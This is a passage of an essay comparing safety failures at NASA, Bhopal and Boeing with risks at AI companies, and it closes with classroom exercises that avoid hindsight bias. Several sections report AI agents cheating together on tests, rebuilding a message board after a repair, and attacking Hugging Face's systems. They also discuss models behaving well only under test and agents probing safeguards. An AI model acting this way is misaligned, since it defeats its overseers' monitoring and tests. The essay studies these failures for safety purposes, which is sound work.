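These reforms all change structures. Investigators also ask for a better safety culture, but the sociologist Susan Silbey doubts that an organisation can create one on purpose. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she reports that references to safety culture in popular and academic writing more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. She argues that managers can't adjust culture directly, because it is both a product of what people do and the setting in which they do it. Managers who try often end up measuring the attitudes of the workers with the least authority. At Bhopal, that would have meant training the man with the hose to care more about safety while his managers left the refrigeration off, which would have been another way of blaming front-line workers.

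The usual reply is that organisations should change what people do instead of how they feel. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, holds that shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do. Andrew Hopkins, an expert on oil and gas accidents, makes the point more bluntly in a working paper, "Why safety cultures don't work", which Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) discusses. In a passage quoted in a forum copy of the Understanding Society piece, he calls changing how people think "nigh impossible" but believes companies can set up structures to monitor whether people follow procedures. Rules can also change authority, budgets and reporting lines.

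This does not fully answer Silbey, because she also criticises the idea that engineers can design culture into an organisation. NASA's experience supports her criticism. It added a safety office to its organisation chart in 1986, and the office's staff behaved much as one would expect from their funding and authority. Leveson and colleagues are more hopeful and think that engineering the context in which people work can change a safety culture.

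The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Silbey suggests that conflict between competing interests and "countervailing centers of power" can make technology safer, and SUBSAFE's three offices are a good example of both. Her objection is stronger against posters, surveys and speeches about values than against giving a safety official the money to run their own tests and a veto over waivers.

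Rules can give people the power to object, but they can't guarantee that anyone will use it. O'Connor's case is the closest thing to a test of whether the new rules led people to object. He questioned the foam argument in October 2002 and formally opposed a launch in 2006. Seven astronauts had died in between, so the new rules can't fully explain the change.

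## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When O'Connor objected to a launch in 2006, he could point to foam on the tank and to a wing that foam had already broken. Safety staff at an AI company may suspect that a model is dangerous without having anything so definite to show. This is one of five differences that could undermine the comparison between AI and the older industries. They do not all count against it, and some make a lesson from the disasters matter more:

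| Difference | Normalization of deviance | Production pressure | Safety culture | Blame on operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model's dangers are hard to measure | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Unchanged |
| AI has few settled standards | Weaker | Stronger | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI agents may pursue goals and react to tests | Stronger | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stronger |
| AI developers race one another | Unchanged | Stronger | Unchanged | Unchanged |
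| AI developers discuss the risks openly | Slightly weaker | Unchanged | Slightly weaker | Unchanged |

### Dangers that are hard to measure

Thiokol's engineers could measure O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch, which is how we know that NASA's standard slipped. Barkett and colleagues concede that the theory of normalized deviance comes from physical engineering, where investigators can inspect a part and reconstruct what happened to it. An AI model's dangerous properties are harder to measure, and it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system normally works.

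Testing can't easily fill the gap. If a dangerous behaviour has probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean runs, and those runs have to resemble real use. Older industries also faced failures too rare to test for. They relied partly on knowing how each component worked, but nobody understands the inside of a large AI model that well.

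But the shuttle was less well understood than this contrast suggests. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that NASA had known about foam loss for two decades without fully understanding it. It also reports that the shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and that, at any one time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. At Three Mile Island, the operators couldn't work out what was happening inside the reactor because their instruments gave contradictory readings.

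AI is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can repeat a test under different conditions. NASA could not launch Challenger a hundred times at 31°F and a hundred times at 70°F, but OpenAI could repeat its hacking test with different instructions and software and compare how its model behaved.

A company can also check its safeguards even if it can't measure the danger they guard against. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well controls can enforce safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have checked whether monitoring was running on its hacking tests without understanding the model's inner workings.

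The difficulty of measurement mainly weakens normalization of deviance as a diagnosis, because it is hard to show that a standard has slipped without a series of measurements. Barkett and colleagues argue that this difficulty makes the danger worse, since people can't correct what they can't see. That may be true, but the argument also makes the theory hard to refute, because nothing could count against it if both the presence and the absence of visible anomalies are evidence of drift. Safety culture becomes more important, because a company without reliable measurements depends on people to notice and report anything odd.

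### Rules that nobody has written yet

Vaughan's idea applies only where there is a standard to depart from. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it certified the MAX, as Barkett and colleagues note, and AI developers have nothing similar. Barkett and colleagues also cite an old dilemma, that new technologies are easiest to control before they are in wide use, but people don't understand their effects until then. Some early standards for AI will therefore be wrong, and a company that abandons a bad one may be learning.

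Still, a company sets a standard whenever it designs a test. The messages that OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging departed from the design of the company's own test, whatever the rest of the industry did. NASA had a similar standard in its rule against debris. The shuttle broke that rule on its first flight, but the Columbia investigators still described what followed as normalization of deviance. The term can therefore apply to an AI company that has never met its own written rule, though it is much less useful if the company wrote nothing down.

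Technology companies can set limits when they want to. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large internet services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service exceeds its budget, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the process deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

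Kroll and colleagues note that this discipline accepts "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses entirely. The discipline also works partly because downtime costs the company money. If an AI company strictly limited how often agents could escape from tests, it would bear every delay itself, while outsiders such as Hugging Face would get much of the benefit.

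Missing standards make production pressure worse. Because Mulloy objected to a new launch rule, Thiokol's engineers had to justify the rule as well as a delay. People who object to the release of an AI model will have to justify both more often, because fewer rules exist.

### When the operator is an AI agent

AI agents may have goals and may behave differently because someone is testing them, unlike O-rings or methyl isocyanate. They may also work around a repair, which NASA never had to worry about with a repaired joint. OpenAI's agents, for example, rebuilt their message board after a repair had wiped it.

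Layers of safeguards give far less protection against an agent that can search for a way through than against a hazard that meets them by chance. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. A chance hazard will get past all three one time in a million. An agent that can retry, and keep using whatever worked, needs an average of 100 tries for each safeguard, or 300 in total.

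Good test results also become weaker evidence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable AI might behave well while people could still correct it and stop doing so once they no longer could. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, even a long run of good results is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. NASA's 24 safe flights were some evidence about the O-rings, because an O-ring can't recognise a test and change how it performs. The warning against trusting past success therefore applies more strongly to AI.

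Safety engineers have some experience of deliberate harm. Leveson writes that analysts using STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, look for scenarios that lead to a loss, whether the causes are intentional or not. They map the loops in which a controller, either a person or a machine, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller acts on its model of what the process is doing, and an accident can happen when that model is wrong.

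An AI agent fits this scheme well as a controller but less well as the process under control because, unlike a chemical reaction, it can form a model of the people trying to control it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's approach to this harder case. It also draws on research into AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them.

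Bhopal is a partial guide to AI safety. Most of the plant's safeguards would have been useful even against sabotage, but the saboteur in Kalelkar's account did not tamper with them. An AI agent might interfere with its own monitoring, so an AI company also has to check that its safeguards still work as it set them up.

The lesson about blame is probably stronger for AI, even when the agent really is at fault. Union Carbide hired the man who washed the pipes but did not form his character, whereas an AI developer trains its agents, sets their tasks and decides what they can access. People at the blunt end therefore create both the operator and its surroundings. Retraining a model may well be necessary, but the company should still ask why the earlier training produced the behaviour and who decided to give the agents so much access.

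### One shuttle programme, many AI developers

After losing Columbia, NASA grounded the shuttle for almost two and a half years, and no rival shuttle programme overtook it. OpenAI said even its 11-day pause in September 2026 had hurt its competitive position. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had lost nobody, while NASA was responding to the deaths of seven people. But it suggests that a single AI company would struggle to copy reforms that depend on being able to wait.

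Dulac and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on high reliability organisations. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the Navy could delay flights in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime, the Navy has to weigh safety against speed. Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, so they cite individual incidents, including the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. These incidents are weak evidence about carriers, especially since the Vincennes was a cruiser. Their basic objection is still a good one, because the safety record of an organisation that can delay its work is a poor guide to how safe an organisation will be when it believes it has to keep going.

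Some of the older accidents did involve a race, and the 737 MAX is a much closer match to AI than the shuttle is. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to Barkett and colleagues, this was faster and cheaper and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing then gave the new flight-control software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing offered regulators the software's record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

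Competition can also favour safety. AI experts are in such demand that they can choose their employers, and Kroll and colleagues write that some leave companies they think aren't serious about safety, or join ones they think are. This gives companies a commercial reason to be careful, but only if staff can tell which companies are careful.

Rivalry strengthens the lesson about production pressure but makes the usual remedy less effective. A safety officer's veto applies only to their own company's models, and a regulator can bind every company in its country but not a foreign government's programme. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they partly conflate competition between companies with competition between states, which may need different remedies.

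### Companies that publish their own warnings

AI developers write openly about how their products could cause a catastrophe, while NASA and Union Carbide did nothing comparable before their disasters. Barkett and colleagues list this difference as one of the limits of their argument, but add that talking about safety is "part of the commercial identity" of some companies.

Organisations have often known about a danger and still been harmed by it. By 2000, NASA had the Rogers Commission's report, Vaughan's book and the warnings of Harry McDonald's review team, but it still lost Columbia three years later.

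Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The test had worked, but the bank revised its model when it should have reduced the risk.

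Awareness of risk may be more useful when it is public, because employees can cite their company's own warnings when they object to a decision, and outsiders can compare what the company does with what it has said. But awareness did not reliably lead to action at OpenAI, where researchers' concerns halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but the July hacking tests had still run unmonitored.

Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough while the organisation stays the same. This is plausible, though they admit it is easier to assert than to verify. People who know about normalization of deviance should sometimes catch it, which slightly weakens the lessons about drift and safety culture. The lesson about production pressure still holds, because a company can accurately describe a race as dangerous and continue to take part in it.

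### Disasters without a comparison group

Even if an AI company resembled NASA in every way, we could not use the shuttle accidents to work out how likely it was to have a disaster. Investigators rarely read through years of an organisation's memos unless something has gone terribly wrong. Their reports can show that accepted deviations and schedule pressure are common before disasters, but to estimate the risk we also need to know how often the same conditions end safely.

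Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and that 9 of those 10 had normalized deviance beforehand. What this means depends entirely on the other 990:

| Safe organisations that also had normalized deviance | Chance of disaster with it | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|
| 891 of 990 | 9 in 900 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| 99 of 990 | 9 in 108 (8.3%) | 1 in 892 (0.1%) |

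Normalized deviance makes no difference in the first row and makes a disaster about 74 times as likely in the second. A student who read only about the ten disasters could not tell which row was true.

The managers on the Challenger teleconference ignored the flights with undamaged O-rings, and leaving out those successes hid a real danger. A collection of disasters also leaves out successes, which can make an ordinary condition look dangerous.

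There is some evidence that these conditions are very common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered (oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail). They conclude that it is built into organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure. But most organisations in these industries do not have a catastrophe in any given year. If normalization of deviance is that widespread, it must usually cause no catastrophe, at least for a long time.

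The shuttle's waivers also show that an accepted problem is a poor predictor of disaster by itself. NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at a time. Only two accepted problems, the O-rings and the foam, ever destroyed a shuttle, and together they killed 14 people. Even if both had waivers, fewer than one waiver in 1,000 would have led to a disaster. Many of the waivers were probably sensible, so this is not a failure rate for normalized deviance.

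Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were unusually thorough, and they say the cases show how the dynamics work, not how often those dynamics end in failure. Kroll and colleagues point out that the absence of problems does not prove that a system can't fail, so years without an accident don't settle the question either.

Dulac and colleagues argue that safety comparisons should use accident rates for a particular activity over the same operating time. By that measure, aircraft carriers are less safe than their reputation suggests, because landing on one has a relatively high accident rate. The Navy's record of submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE is more useful than another account of a disaster because it includes the years without a loss.

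Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs is a rare source of AI data that includes the uneventful cases. It could help estimate how often agents break out of tests, but not how often a company's carelessness leads to catastrophe. That rate can't be calculated because no company has had an AI catastrophe, and the first might leave no chance to learn from it.

### Is AI too new for existing safety science?

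Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, think the lessons of older industries still apply to AI. They reject the assumption that AI is a "completely novel or alien technology" that needs new safety concepts, which they attribute to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, among others. They see strange behaviour from a complex, poorly understood system as a kind of surprise that ordinary hardware also produces. On one shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, a different kind of electronic component, and the control modules then registered conflicting sensor readings.

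They also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, especially from hypothetical future inventions. They argue that harm comes from interactions between models, people, companies and incentives. Making a model more accurate or better aligned improves one component, but the system can still be harmful. More accurate image recognition, for example, can make surveillance more effective. They want AI safety to focus on harms that are already happening, particularly to marginalised communities. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly uses Leveson's work to address emerging harm and injustice.

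People who think advanced AI needs its own theory can accept much of this, including that harm comes from interactions. They can still argue that AI is unlike any component earlier safety engineers had to manage, because it may understand the controls and work around them. A theory of organisations can explain why a company left the monitoring off, but not why a model looked for a way around its controls or whether the next model will do the same.

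The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. Kroll and colleagues could have predicted that monitoring would be missing and that information would not reach the right people. But the way the agents helped each other cheat is hard to compare with a cracked diode. Some of the risk came from the AI, and refusing to ask about it makes it harder to prevent. Asking need not distract from the company's failures, since the company trained the agents.

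Kroll and colleagues are also unfair to Hendrycks, or at least to his later work. His textbook has a chapter on safety engineering, and he says he wants to replace people's implicit ideas about AI risk with "explicit, time-tested models". He treats organisational risks and "rogue AIs" as separate categories, each with its own later chapter, but notes that many of the frameworks apply to more than one.

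He does warn readers against anchoring on rockets or power plants, which means starting from a familiar technology and adjusting too little for the differences. For example, engineers often add a backup in case a part fails, but two copies of the same AI model are likely to share the same flaws, so one copy checking the other's work may miss the same errors. His warning is about copying methods, though, and the Challenger case supports it, because the joint's movement loosened both the main O-ring and its backup at once.

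Leveson's more basic objection is that the old methods no longer suit even chemical plants. In her 2026 paper, she writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents start with a failed component. But software, like the Mars Polar Lander's, usually causes accidents by doing what its developers intended.

Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The safety devices worked as designed. One of them closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas that was raising the pressure. Everyone believed, because of earlier tests, that the catalyst could not react with the chemical used to warm it. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites without causing an explosion.

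An AI company that relies on safety tests of an earlier model makes the same kind of assumption. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a safety analysis and watching for signs that they are no longer true. This should carry over to AI better than most of the older tools, because it doesn't require knowing how a component will fail.

It is less clear that her whole approach carries over. Leveson warns that bringing AI into process control will make things harder for operators, who already spend much of their time supervising automation. She is discussing AI as plant equipment, so her warning does not show that STAMP can handle an agent that works against its controls. Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP but ask whether it needs changes for systems that learn their behaviour from data, and they worry that people will treat a completed analysis as proof of safety. A reviewer of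 Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* on the forum LessWrong is more confident, writing that STAMP and its related methods will be "way more effective at preventing bad outcomes" than current ones.

A fair trial is possible, and Leveson describes one at a fertiliser plant, where separate expert teams analysed the same design without knowing that it had later led to an accident. The team using HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation, recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that contributed to a hydrogen fire. Researchers could give the design of OpenAI's July test to teams that had not heard about the attack, some using STPA and others using methods made for AI, and see which noticed that the agents could talk to each other.

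## How to teach the cases without hindsight

Experts who had never heard of the Hugging Face attack could judge OpenAI's test on its design alone. Students can rarely judge Challenger, Columbia and Bhopal that way, because they usually know before reading the first memo that people died. The Online Ethics Center's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster*, a guide for instructors, opens with the deaths of the seven astronauts and then lists the causes. A student who then reads Boisjoly's warnings will struggle to see why anyone needed convincing.

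### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments that measured hindsight bias in students in Israel (reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each group's sentence named a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

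| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students not told the outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| Total | 99.7% | 170.6% |

If the students had judged only the account, the last column would also have added up to about 100%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four different events. In all 24, students told of an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is a concern for anyone who teaches disasters.

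Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought were relevant. The students read that British officers had become cautious only after defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, those who didn't know the outcome rated this fact 4.28 on average, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Ebeling's "HELP!" report now looks like an obvious alarm, probably for the same reason. In 1985 it concerned one of some 4,000 critical components.

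Asking people to ignore the outcome doesn't help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. Fischhoff and a colleague also asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened.

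Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication-tracking page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but a teacher shouldn't promise that it will show up in every class.

Students can also reasonably learn from an outcome. The loss of Challenger, for example, was strong evidence against management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. But the people on the teleconference didn't have this evidence. Students who assume they did have to explain why the managers ignored an obvious danger, and the easiest explanations are stupidity and greed. Fischhoff writes that to an observer with hindsight, a decision-maker's bad luck looks like "incompetence, folly, or worse". Students who see the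 managers as fools will also have little reason to think they could make the same decision themselves.

### Racing on disguised O-ring data

The simplest way to avoid hindsight is to have students make the decision before they know which disaster the case is based on. "Carter Racing", by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, disguises the Challenger O-ring data as a story about a motor-racing team, and business schools have used it for more than thirty years. *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) tells the same story with new names. The team's engine has failed in 7 of its 24 races, and one of the owners has an hour to decide whether to run in the next one. The temperature is 40°F, and the coldest race so far was at 53°F.

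The first handout gives students reasons to race. The team is $25,000 in debt, and withdrawing would raise this to $42,500. The team has finished in the top five in half its races, and doing so again should win it a sponsorship worth $1 million a year. Another engine failure on national television would lose it that sponsor and a $500,000 oil contract. Pat, the engine mechanic, thinks cold weather is breaking the head gasket, a seal in the engine. Robin, the chief mechanic, disagrees and attaches a graph of the seven failures, which are spread across the range of temperatures. In a second handout, the owner reminds Pat that a gasket also failed at 75°F, and Pat admits being unsure that temperature is the problem.

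Fry (2021) reports in *When Graphs Are a Matter of Life and Death* that almost everyone chooses to race, and almost nobody asks about the 17 races without an engine failure. She gives no figures, so this is better read as teachers' experience than as a measured result. The teacher then adds the missing races to the graph. All of them took place above 65°F, so every race at or below that temperature had an engine failure. Students learn only afterwards that the data came from the shuttle.

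This works well against the belief that only a fool would have launched. But the disguise changes the problem, because each of the seven points on the racing graph is a blown engine, whereas each one in the original data was a shuttle that returned safely with damaged O-rings. Students who race have ignored seven failures, while NASA's managers had seen 24 successes. Fry writes that the race would almost certainly end in catastrophe, which is roughly true of the racing team's engine but not of Challenger, since most damaged O-rings still sealed. A teacher should explain this afterwards, or students will leave thinking that the real managers had seen a 29% failure rate.

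Other exercises use the same data with less disguise or none. Franklin's *A Challenging Case of Data Analysis*, written for high school and undergraduate students, reveals the disaster only in its third part. Anderson and Fishkin's *Flight Shuttle Databases for CSE 510 Homework assignment* (2003) had computing students play a Thiokol engineer with 90 minutes to prepare charts for NASA. The students already knew that the launch was dangerous, so the assignment gave them practice in persuasion but did not remove hindsight.

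### Bhopal in three stages

In her class at MIT, Leveson addresses a different temptation, which is to blame the worker who washed the pipes and look no further. Her slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, present the facts of Bhopal in three stages. The first covers the equipment the plant was supposed to have and the events of the night, including the missing slip blind and the postponed search for the leak. Students then say what caused the accident and what else they want to know. At this point, the worker and his supervisor are the obvious people to blame.

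In the second stage, students learn which safeguards were off, broken or too small. Leveson asks whether their view has changed, which causes they would add and what they still want to know. The third stage covers falling demand, staff cuts, the 1982 audit and earlier accidents. She then asks whether they see any other factors and whether these are unique to Bhopal.

The slides contain no student answers, so it is unclear how many students start by blaming the worker or how much their views change. The order of the facts also pushes students towards Leveson's conclusion. A teacher could test this by giving another class the management history first and seeing whether those students blame the worker less, or just blame whoever they heard about first.

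The exercise does little to reduce hindsight bias, because the first slide on Bhopal calls it the worst industrial accident in history. A teacher could fix this by adding an earlier stage with no accident. Students would play managers at an unnamed, loss-making chemical plant in June 1984. They would be given the 1982 audit, a refrigeration unit that local managers say is too small, and instructions to cut losses. They would then choose what to cut.

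### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

Carter Racing can leave students believing that Challenger was lost because nobody drew the right graph. The best-known source of this idea is *Visual Explanations* (1997), by Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data. He examined the 13 charts that Thiokol's engineers prepared for the teleconference. None plotted O-ring damage against temperature, and they left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights. Tufte drew a scatterplot of all the flights, in which damage rises as temperature falls, and wrote that with the correct plot or table "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". A LibreTexts statistics textbook repeats his argument in its chapter *Data Visualization*.

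Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn this graph because they had O-ring temperatures for only two of the flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, among other data, in September 1985, but the engineers received none of it. Even the simple count of warm and cold flights, which looks easy now, needed the missing temperatures. Fry's claim that nobody seems to have asked for the other flights may be true of the teleconference, but it is unfair to Boisjoly.

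Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte measured the wrong things. His vertical axis combines several kinds of damage into one score, but the engineers were mainly afraid of *blow-by*, hot gas getting past a ring that had not sealed. His horizontal axis, they say, mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures. When the January 1985 flight took off, the air was 64°F, but the O-rings were still about 53°F after days of cold. A hurried plot of air temperatures from weather records would have moved this flight, the most alarming one, 11 degrees towards the warm end.

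Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so his account deserves some caution. He and his co-authors concede that the engineers could have presented their case better, and that two flights are weak evidence of a trend. Tufte is also right that nobody can judge the effect of temperature without data from the undamaged flights.

But his claim that the graph would have stopped the launch is too strong. Managers had been accepting O-ring damage for years, so a graph showing that more was likely might not have shocked them. A scatterplot also couldn't have given Lund the proof of danger he thought he needed. A teacher can present the graph as something that might have helped, and ask why the engineers never got their data.

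### Was it "organizational negligence"?

The study page *Organizational Risks* asks for examples of catastrophes without competition or malice. Its model answer is that Challenger "was caused by organizational negligence, not competition". This answer is easy to remember and mark, but both of its claims are misleading.

"Negligence" suggests that people were careless, but in Vaughan's account careful procedures led them to accept the risk. The word has some basis, since Marshall did break reporting rules, but it obscures the role of those procedures, which is the part of the story a careful AI company most needs to hear.

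"Not competition" is fair if it means that no rival was about to overtake NASA, but students may wrongly conclude that there was no production pressure either. A better answer is: "NASA was not racing a rival, but it was under pressure from its own launch schedule. Over several years, its engineers and managers had also come to accept O-ring damage that the design did not allow." This leaves open whether the schedule decided the launch, because nobody has proved that it did.

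### Does teaching with cases change anyone?

Most of the relevant research is about courses in research ethics, which often use cases. In 2009, Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest overall benefit that varied with content and teaching method, according to InterNICHE's *Studies Database*. A later analysis of 66 studies, with 10,069 participants, found sizable benefits and better results from recent courses. Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues agree in *How Do We Know What Works?* that ethics training has a positive effect on average, but they note that it varies considerably.

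These averages are encouraging, but they cover whole courses, so they can't show how much the cases contributed. Evaluators usually measure knowledge, attitudes or answers to hypothetical problems, and seldom what people do at work. A student can write an excellent answer about Roger Boisjoly and still fail to raise a safety concern at work two years later. The National Academies committee that commissioned Mumford's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* thought the evidence needed strengthening.

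No published study seems to have tested these accident cases on AI safety students. A teacher could easily start by randomly giving half a class the ordinary Challenger story and the other half a version without the outcome. Three months later, all the students would analyse an unfamiliar AI incident. A marker who did not know which version each student had read would count how often they asked for missing data or looked for causes beyond the operator. Their answers would not show how they would act at work, but would at least show whether they could apply the lesson to a new problem.

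### A lesson in three decisions

The following lesson takes about two hours and needs three handouts. For each decision, students first work alone, writing down whether they would go ahead, how likely they think disaster is, and what they would most like to know. They write this down because people misremember their own predictions, as they did in the study of Nixon's trips.

| Decision | What students see | What the teacher holds back |
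|---|---|---|
| Launch a rocket in the cold | The O-ring evidence up to the eve of the Challenger launch, disguised | The other flights' temperatures and the accident |
| Release an AI model | The public facts about GPT-6.1 Astra, disguised | What OpenAI decided |
| Launch over a safety chief's objection | The case for and against the shuttle launch that O'Connor opposed in 2006, disguised | The safe landing, from half the class |

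The first handout describes "seals" made by an invented company and gives temperatures in Celsius, which makes Challenger a little harder to recognise. Students who recognise it anyway should say so on their sheet. It contains these facts:

- All 24 earlier flights came back safely.
- On the coldest flight, with the seals at 12°C, hot gas got past the main seal in two joints. It blackened the grease around 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of the other's.
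- Gas also got past main seals on a flight at 24°C, but the marks were smaller and light grey.
- In a bench test, a squeezed seal kept contact with the metal at 38°C. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 24°C and for more than ten minutes at 10°C.
- Four motors fired on the ground with their seals at 8 to 10°C did not leak.
- Five months ago, the customer decided to keep flying during a redesign, because waiting for the new part would take two years.
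- The forecast for tomorrow's launch is about −2°C.

The teacher tells half the class to approve the launch unless they can show that it will fail, and the other half to refuse unless they can show that it is safe. If the two halves vote differently on the same evidence, students have seen the effect of reversing the burden of proof. If anyone asks for the temperatures of the other flights, the teacher gives the answer Boisjoly got, that someone requested them months ago and nothing came. After the vote, the teacher hands out the full table of flights, lets students revise their estimates, and then reveals the accident.

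Some students will say that NASA's earlier decision to keep flying was obviously wrong. The teacher can then point out that five more flights landed safely before the Challenger accident. Anyone who judged the decision by its results would have approved of it until the accident.

For the AI decision, students learn that a company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems in July and that a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error in September. The company's researchers are worried about unauthorised behaviour in a model it is about to release, and the company says that an earlier pause hurt its competitive position. Students can release the model, restrict who may use it, or hold it back. The public record omits most of the test results that OpenAI's managers had, and a teacher should not invent them. Students should write down which test result would change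 their decision.

Students hand in their answers before learning what happened. At the end of the lesson, the teacher can tell them that OpenAI shelved the model and released a successor about seven weeks later. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the shelved model, so the class has to discuss the students' reasons rather than who guessed correctly.

The third handout describes a shuttle launch that the safety chief and chief engineer oppose because foam might come off the tank. The head of the agency wants to go ahead because the crew could shelter in a space station if the shuttle were damaged. Half the students also read that the flight went well. All of them then estimate how risky the launch was on the morning it took off, in a small version of Fischhoff's experiment. A single class split into two groups of 15 would have only about a one in three chance of showing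 a statistically significant difference, even if the effect were as large as the one Chen and colleagues found, so it is worth combining results from several years.

By this point, many students will have learned to refuse everything, so the lesson needs a case that ended safely. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right to overrule his safety chief, because a launch with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster still ends well 98% of the time. Students who refused the launch should say how long they would have grounded the shuttle and what evidence would have satisfied them. Those who approved it should say what they would have done if the crew had reached the station in a damaged shuttle. The teacher can mark both groups on those answers.
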